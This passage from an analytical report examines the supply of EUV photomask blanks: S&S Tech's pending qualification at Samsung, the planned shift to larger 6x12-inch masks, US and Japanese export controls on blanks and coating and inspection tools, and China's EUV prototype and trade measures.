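Samsung might save more by bargaining with Hoya than by buying from S&S Tech. If S&S Tech supplied a tenth of Samsung's blanks at a 20 per cent discount, Samsung's total bill would fall by 2 per cent. A 5 per cent discount from Hoya on the other nine-tenths would save 4.5 per cent. But Hoya has little reason to offer a discount while it is turning down orders, and for now Samsung probably cares more about getting enough blanks than about their price.

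### How close S&S Tech is

The evidence for an early approval is better than it was in 2021. S&S Tech has a finished factory and films that meet the specification, and Samsung has tested the company's blanks on a production line. The shortage gives Samsung a strong reason to complete the approval, and it could start by using the blanks for layers that tolerate a few defects.

Yet Samsung was said to be in its final evaluation of S&S Tech's blanks in January 2026 and again in November. The remaining problem is particles, which S&S Tech was already working on five years ago. Approval for a few layers in 2027 is plausible, but given this record, there is little reason to trust a specific date until Samsung places production orders.

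An order for even a tenth of Samsung's projected need for 2027 would be about 690 blanks. That is half of the projected increase in its need over 2026, and enough for about 45 sets of masks at 4 nanometres, where Samsung has been testing the product. The order would not directly add to the supply of the phase-shift blanks that chipmakers use at 2 nanometres. S&S Tech was already developing a phase-shift version in 2021, but that version would need its own tests. Until it is ready, the company would compete mainly in the older grades, where Hoya cuts prices every year.

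### Other possible suppliers

A fourth contender outside China is hard to identify. MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* names Shin-Etsu Chemical, a large Japanese materials company, among the makers of blanks, along with ULVAC Coating, Telic and others. But the listing covers all kinds of blanks without separating EUV from DUV, so it is unclear whether Shin-Etsu sells EUV blanks, has supplied samples or has given up trying.

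QYResearch lists Applied Materials and Photronics as EUV blank companies, but other evidence suggests they have different roles. Applied Materials sells mask-etching machines. Stern and colleagues studied which new absorber materials such a machine could remove, which is relevant to the design of future blanks but is not evidence that the company sells any. Photronics makes masks and discusses blanks as a buyer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, Photronics' chief technology officer, Christopher Progler, names cheaper EUV blanks as one way to lower the cost of masks. S&S Tech is the only firm outside Japan and China with a documented EUV blank in a chipmaker's final tests.

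### The move to larger masks

A change in the size of the mask could alter the competition among suppliers in the 2030s. Today's EUV machines shrink the pattern fourfold in both directions, so the 10.4 by 13.2 centimetre field on the mask becomes 26 by 33 millimetres on the wafer, or 858 square millimetres. That is large enough for the biggest AI processors, which reach about 800 square millimetres, according to TechSpot.

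High-NA machines print finer detail by collecting light over a wider range of angles. If they kept the fourfold reduction of earlier machines, the light arriving at the mask would spread so widely that it overlapped with the reflected light, and some rays would arrive at angles that the multilayer reflects poorly. *Highlights of the mask industry workshop on 6"x12" mask format for EUVL* (Abboud, 2023) explains that the designers avoided this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. A mask of the same size therefore prints a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the former area. Doubling the mask's length in the eightfold direction, from 6 by 6 inches to 6 by 12, would restore the full field.

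Chipmakers can use high-NA machines without the larger mask by arranging a design to fit the smaller field, or by printing a large chip in two halves and joining them, which is called stitching. Intel already uses high-NA for some layers of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors and offers its customers both methods, according to its joint statement with ASML (2026). The larger mask would remove the need for stitching and let the machines process more wafers. At the 2023 workshop that Abboud describes, ASML's representatives estimated the gain at 15 to 40 per cent, depending on how the masks are laid out.

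On 8 September 2026 ASML issued separate statements with TSMC, Samsung and Intel in support of the change. Chen (2026) notes in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks* that only TSMC attached a timetable. According to its statement, TSMC intends to use high-NA in volume production from 2030, initially with today's masks. The 12-inch pilot line is due by 2031, and full readiness by 2033. Samsung plans to use high-NA for DRAM by 2028, according to its statement. SK Hynix said it was considering joining the mask initiative, 박 and 황 (2026) report in *중은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*.

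These dates may slip as well. In 2023 the workshop's participants expected a pilot line close to 2028, and the target has moved back three years in the three years since. All three chipmakers publicly back the current plan, which makes it more credible, but much of the mask industry's equipment must change before anyone can use the new format.

In principle, a new format gives newcomers an opening, because Hoya and AGC will also need new equipment and will have to learn how to keep a larger plate clean and its films uniform. The blank suppliers at the 2023 workshop were confident that they could make the larger plates. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, suggests in the Semiconductor Engineering discussion that a small supplier might also specialise in one type of absorber. Chipmakers now use one kind of blank for most layers, but high-NA may call for different absorbers for lines and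 for contact holes.

The firms that already make the cleanest blanks have an advantage in yield. At today's mask size, a maker with 0.001 defects per square centimetre gets about 3.4 times as many defect-free blanks as one with 0.01. Doubling the printed area would raise that ratio to nearly 12. Pattern shifting would reduce the advantage, but a mask maker would have more defects to hide on each blank.

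The cost of new equipment also favours the incumbents. Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at the memory maker Micron, expects ASML to extend the larger format to its ordinary EUV machines, because it would raise their output too. S&S Tech would then have to re-equip the lines it has just installed in Yongin, possibly before recovering their cost. AGC controls its own glass, which could help it because the larger format requires a larger glass plate.

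Blank makers will have to deliver usable 12-inch samples by about 2031, when TSMC plans to begin qualifying production lines and suppliers for the new format, according to Huang. Hoya and AGC can pay for that development with revenue from the blanks they already sell. S&S Tech's best chance of doing the same is to win orders for 6-inch blanks first. On the current timetable, 6-inch blanks will remain the standard for both generations of EUV machine until at least 2033.

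## Export controls and China's lack of EUV blanks

A Chinese company that wanted to follow S&S Tech into making EUV blanks could not legally obtain American coating machines or Japanese inspection machines. Governments control exports of the blanks and of the equipment for making and inspecting them under separate rules, which date from different times and differ in scope.

### What the rules cover

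The US list of export-controlled goods, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, has an entry specifically for EUV blanks. In the August 2026 version, entry 3B001.j covers mask "substrate blanks" that have a molybdenum and silicon reflector, are designed for EUV lithography and comply with the industry standard SEMI P37. Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send these blanks to China, but a standing exception lets them ship to many other countries without applying for one.

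The US list's entry for mask blanks almost certainly comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that agree on a common list of sensitive goods. The evidence is indirect. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) includes three kinds of machine for growing crystal films, and the US list puts those three under the same national-security rule as blanks. The US list puts a fourth kind, which is not on the Wassenaar list, under a newer rule aimed at China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Blanks also appear in an older version of the US list, which the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor reproduced in its *Annex A ECCN categories*.

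Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement applies its control lists through national law, and the Arrangement has no licensing office of its own. Its *Control Lists* page shows Japan, South Korea and the United States among the members. Russia is also a member, which makes it hard to add new items by consensus. When the European Union updated its own list in November 2025, it included items on which the international groups could not agree unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

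The controls on machines developed outside that consensus. In October 2023, BIS widened its controls on chipmaking equipment with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The US list now covers machines that deposit the multilayer for EUV masks by ion beam or a related method, and machines that inspect EUV blanks or patterned masks. Exporting either type to Macau or to arms-embargoed countries, including China, requires a licence.

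Since 23 July 2023, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has controlled exports of 23 more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Eleven are for deposition and one is for inspection, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items*. DIGITIMES expected them to include deposition equipment for EUV masks and defect inspection systems for blanks and finished masks. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* names Lasertec among the ten companies affected. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that the controls apply to every destination. Lasertec would therefore need a licence to ship a machine for inspecting blanks even to South Korea.

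| Item | US licence needed for | Japanese licence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV blank (3B001.j) | China and many other countries, with exceptions for some | Probably needed under Japan's older, Wassenaar-based list |
| Machine that deposits the multilayer (3B001.k) | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China | Needed for every destination since July 2023 |
| Machine that inspects blanks or masks (3B002.c) | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China | Needed for every destination since July 2023 |

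The most important controls on the machines are those of the countries that make them, the United States for Veeco's deposition systems and Japan for Lasertec's inspection tools. American law has much less practical effect on blanks, because Hoya and AGC do not make them in the United States. Hoya ships its blanks from Japan or Singapore. Singapore does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so shipments from there depend on its own law on strategic goods.

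BIS also claims authority over some foreign-made equipment that relies on American technology, and it extended that claim in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Japan is among the countries excluded from some of these requirements, but Singapore and South Korea are not, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024). The extension covers manufacturing equipment, so it probably does not apply to blanks coated in Singapore.

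A buyer who could not get a blank might order a finished mask from a foreign mask shop instead. BIS addressed this in September 2024 with *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). Finished EUV masks now need a US licence for every destination, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Formally, this control is broader than the one on blanks.

The export-control entry for mask blanks covers only plates that already have a reflector, so it excludes bare low-expansion glass. The blanks must also meet SEMI P37, which describes today's 6-inch format. A 12-inch blank might fall outside the entry unless regulators revise it or the standards body revises P37 before the first pilot line for larger masks, due in 2031.

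In late 2026 Congress was concentrating on lithography machines. The MATCH Act, attached to the Senate's defence bill, would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China. These are the most capable DUV lithography machines, and they print through a film of water. According to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on lithography, the Senate version would also stop companies from servicing scanners already in China.

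### China's EUV machine

Chinese chipmakers have been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to export them to China, as 박 and 황 report. China has since tried to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that a team had completed a prototype early that year. According to TrendForce's summary of the report (2025), the machine generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

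The prototype's builders salvaged parts from older machines and bought others through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, which also draws on Reuters. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still not produced any chips in August 2026. In October 2026, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

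The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. The company says 90 per cent of it is Chinese-made, and Li (2026) writes in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production. The industry long treated 250 watts as the minimum for volume production. Delivering the same dose of light at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long as at 250 watts.

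Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn of Hanyang University thought China's announcements of progress might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their restrictions. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Ahn also noted that China had announced a DUV machine some years earlier, but he had yet to hear of its use in mass production.

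That comparison has become less discouraging for China, which began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). But James puts planned output at five lithography machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML, and the Financial Times reported in September that Chinese chipmakers were still testing the advanced models. The main advanced model uses lenses from Germany's Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

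A first EUV chip from China around 2030 is therefore possible, but volume production would come later. A machine can print one working chip even if it is slow and often breaks down, but a production machine has to run nearly all the time.

### A laboratory mirror and a production blank

Mirrors are among the prototype's biggest problems, according to TechRepublic, but solving them would only partly help China make blanks. The mirrors that steer light through an EUV machine have the same kind of molybdenum-silicon coating as a blank, but they must meet different requirements. Light from each point on the mask spreads over a broad patch of each projection mirror, so a bump a few nanometres high on a mirror slightly dims the whole image and prints no recognisable mark. The same bump on the mask can close a gap between two lines on every chip, because the mask is in focus.

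The main difficulty for mirror makers is getting the exact curve of the surface, while for blank makers it is avoiding particles and pits. A Chinese team that learned to make good mirrors would know how to deposit even, reflective films, which blank makers already considered routine before EUV went into production. But it would still have to learn to coat many plates in a row with almost no defects.

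Chinese researchers have shown competence in EUV optics and simulation. Groups at Tongji University in Shanghai and at the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics have published work on molybdenum-silicon mirrors for years. The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics has published methods for working out the shape of a buried phase defect from EUV images. However, no Chinese company is known to have published defect counts over the full 137 square centimetres of the printed field for many plates, which would be evidence of a production blank.

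A Chinese blank maker would also have trouble qualifying its product, because qualification involves printing wafers and China has no EUV machine that can do this reliably. The company's engineers could count particles and measure reflectivity, but they would have little way to learn which buried defects show up on the wafer. S&S Tech has been able to test its blanks on Samsung's production line and still has not qualified.

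Inspection may be an easier place to start than lithography. An inspection tool lights only a small area at a time and needs much less power than a scanner, so a source too weak to print chips might still be useful for finding defects. Ahn told Jo that Esol, a Korean equipment maker, already develops EUV sources for inspection systems. But the light source is only one part of an inspection tool, and Lasertec and its research partners took about sixteen years to go from a proof of concept to a product.

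China could be closer to making its own coating machine. James reports that Chinese toolmakers sell a lot of deposition equipment, though most of it coats wafers, which have different limits on buried defects. A Chinese copy of Veeco's system would have to be as clean as the original, and it is hard to judge from sales whether Chinese toolmakers could do this.

### Chinese demand for DUV blanks

The ban on EUV machines has probably increased China's need for DUV mask blanks. Chinese chipmakers produce advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, each time with a different mask. If a design had 15 layers that another chipmaker would print with EUV, and each took three DUV exposures, those layers would need 45 masks instead of 15.

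Hoya reports that its DUV blank sales grew steadily in FY25, helped by higher demand from China and a shift toward higher-value products for chips that also use EUV. In December 2025 it told investors that inquiries from China were growing, although DUV sales are usually stable, and that it was still assessing whether the growth would last. Some buyers may be stockpiling in case the rules tighten. Entry 3B001 has no equivalent control on DUV blanks, so Hoya can sell Chinese chipmakers a product that helps them work around the lack of EUV.

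In September 2025 Fusion New Material, a Chinese maker of silver paste for solar cells, announced a plan to acquire the DUV blank business of SK Enpulse, a Korean company in the SK group, for about 68 billion won. The deal would give Fusion experience in polishing, coating and cleaning plates and a product to sell to Chinese mask shops, but not a multilayer process or a way to find phase defects. S&S Tech, which also started with transparent blanks, was still removing particles nine years into its EUV programme.

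### Blanks as a point of control

In theory, EUV mask blanks are well suited to export controls. Hoya and AGC are both Japanese, so one government can oversee nearly all the supply by monitoring two companies that know their customers well. Chipmakers also need new blanks regularly, whereas an EUV scanner can print for many years once installed. If China built a working scanner, it would need a steady supply of blanks to use it.

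For now, however, China's main obstacle is the scanner. China has no EUV production line that a shortage of blanks could stop, so refusing to sell it blanks today costs Hoya and AGC little and causes China little delay, though it does make the prototype scanner harder to test.

A prototype also needs very few blanks. Ten sets of masks for a chip with 15 EUV layers would take 150, less than 3 per cent of what Samsung will use in 2026. A state programme could make that many even at a yield too low for any business to accept. If its process left 0.05 defects per square centimetre, halfway between the two worst cases in the earlier table, and its mask makers could hide up to three defects under the pattern, about 9 per cent of the plates would be usable. The programme would have to coat roughly 1,700 plates to get 150 usable ones, which would be expensive but feasible.

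At the same yield, matching Samsung's 5,500 blanks a year would mean coating more than 60,000 plates and throwing away over nine in ten. The control on blanks would therefore matter most between the first Chinese EUV chip and mass production. Controls on deposition and inspection machines would matter even more, because a maker needs good machines to raise its yield.

Smuggling would reduce the effect on small programmes. A blank fits in a carrying case, while an EUV scanner fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to install it. The middlemen who reportedly found parts for the prototype could presumably look for blanks too. Hoya and AGC could notice thousands of diverted blanks a year much more easily than a few dozen. METI does not control the re-export of equipment that has left Japan legally, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*, though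 the ministry can ask the exporter to report it.

The analysts cited here mostly discuss lithography machines, but their reasoning also applies to blanks. According to @lithos_graphein, Washington assumes it is racing to close gaps in the controls before Chinese tools make them irrelevant. 박 and 황 report a Financial Times warning that American controls could push Chinese companies to work together and so speed up the development of Chinese equipment. Huawei already funds lithography suppliers and is urging the chipmaker SMIC to adopt their machines, according to Stanciuc.

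That risk is greatest where Chinese factories would otherwise buy foreign products, as they do with DUV machines, because a ban gives domestic suppliers paying customers. China has hardly any customers for EUV blanks, so a Chinese supplier would depend on state money until the country has a working EUV scanner. Tighter controls on DUV blanks would affect Chinese chip production sooner, but they would also give a protected market to a business like the one Fusion set out to buy.

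### Chinese measures against Japan

China also has export controls, and in 2026 it used several trade measures against Japan. In June it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 more on a watchlist, citing national security, according to *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026). These measures restrict or scrutinise sales of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to the listed organisations. They could affect blank production if a listed company, or one of its suppliers, relied on such goods from China.

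China has also restricted mineral exports. *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes the concern over tungsten, which chipmakers use widely. *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (ETNews, 2026) reports that by December a shortage of parts containing germanium was disrupting production at makers of laser equipment.

China is a leading producer of molybdenum, the metal in the blanks' mirrors, but would find it hard to hurt blank makers by withholding it. A blank's fifty molybdenum films, each 3 nanometres thick, weigh about 35 milligrams in total. All the blanks Samsung will use in 2026 contain less than 200 grams. Even if 99 per cent of the metal missed the blanks during coating, makers would need only about 20 kilograms for these blanks, which they could easily keep in stock. A shortage of machine parts is a more realistic danger, because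 one missing component can stop a coating or inspection system.

Beijing could also restrict what Japanese companies sell in China. In September 2026 Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit Japanese exports of a chemical used in chipmaking, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Hoya has more to lose from such restrictions than from a molybdenum shortage, because it sells DUV blanks to China and makes masks for display panels in Chongqing. But restricting Hoya's DUV blanks would also hurt Chinese chipmakers, who need more of them while they have to work without EUV.
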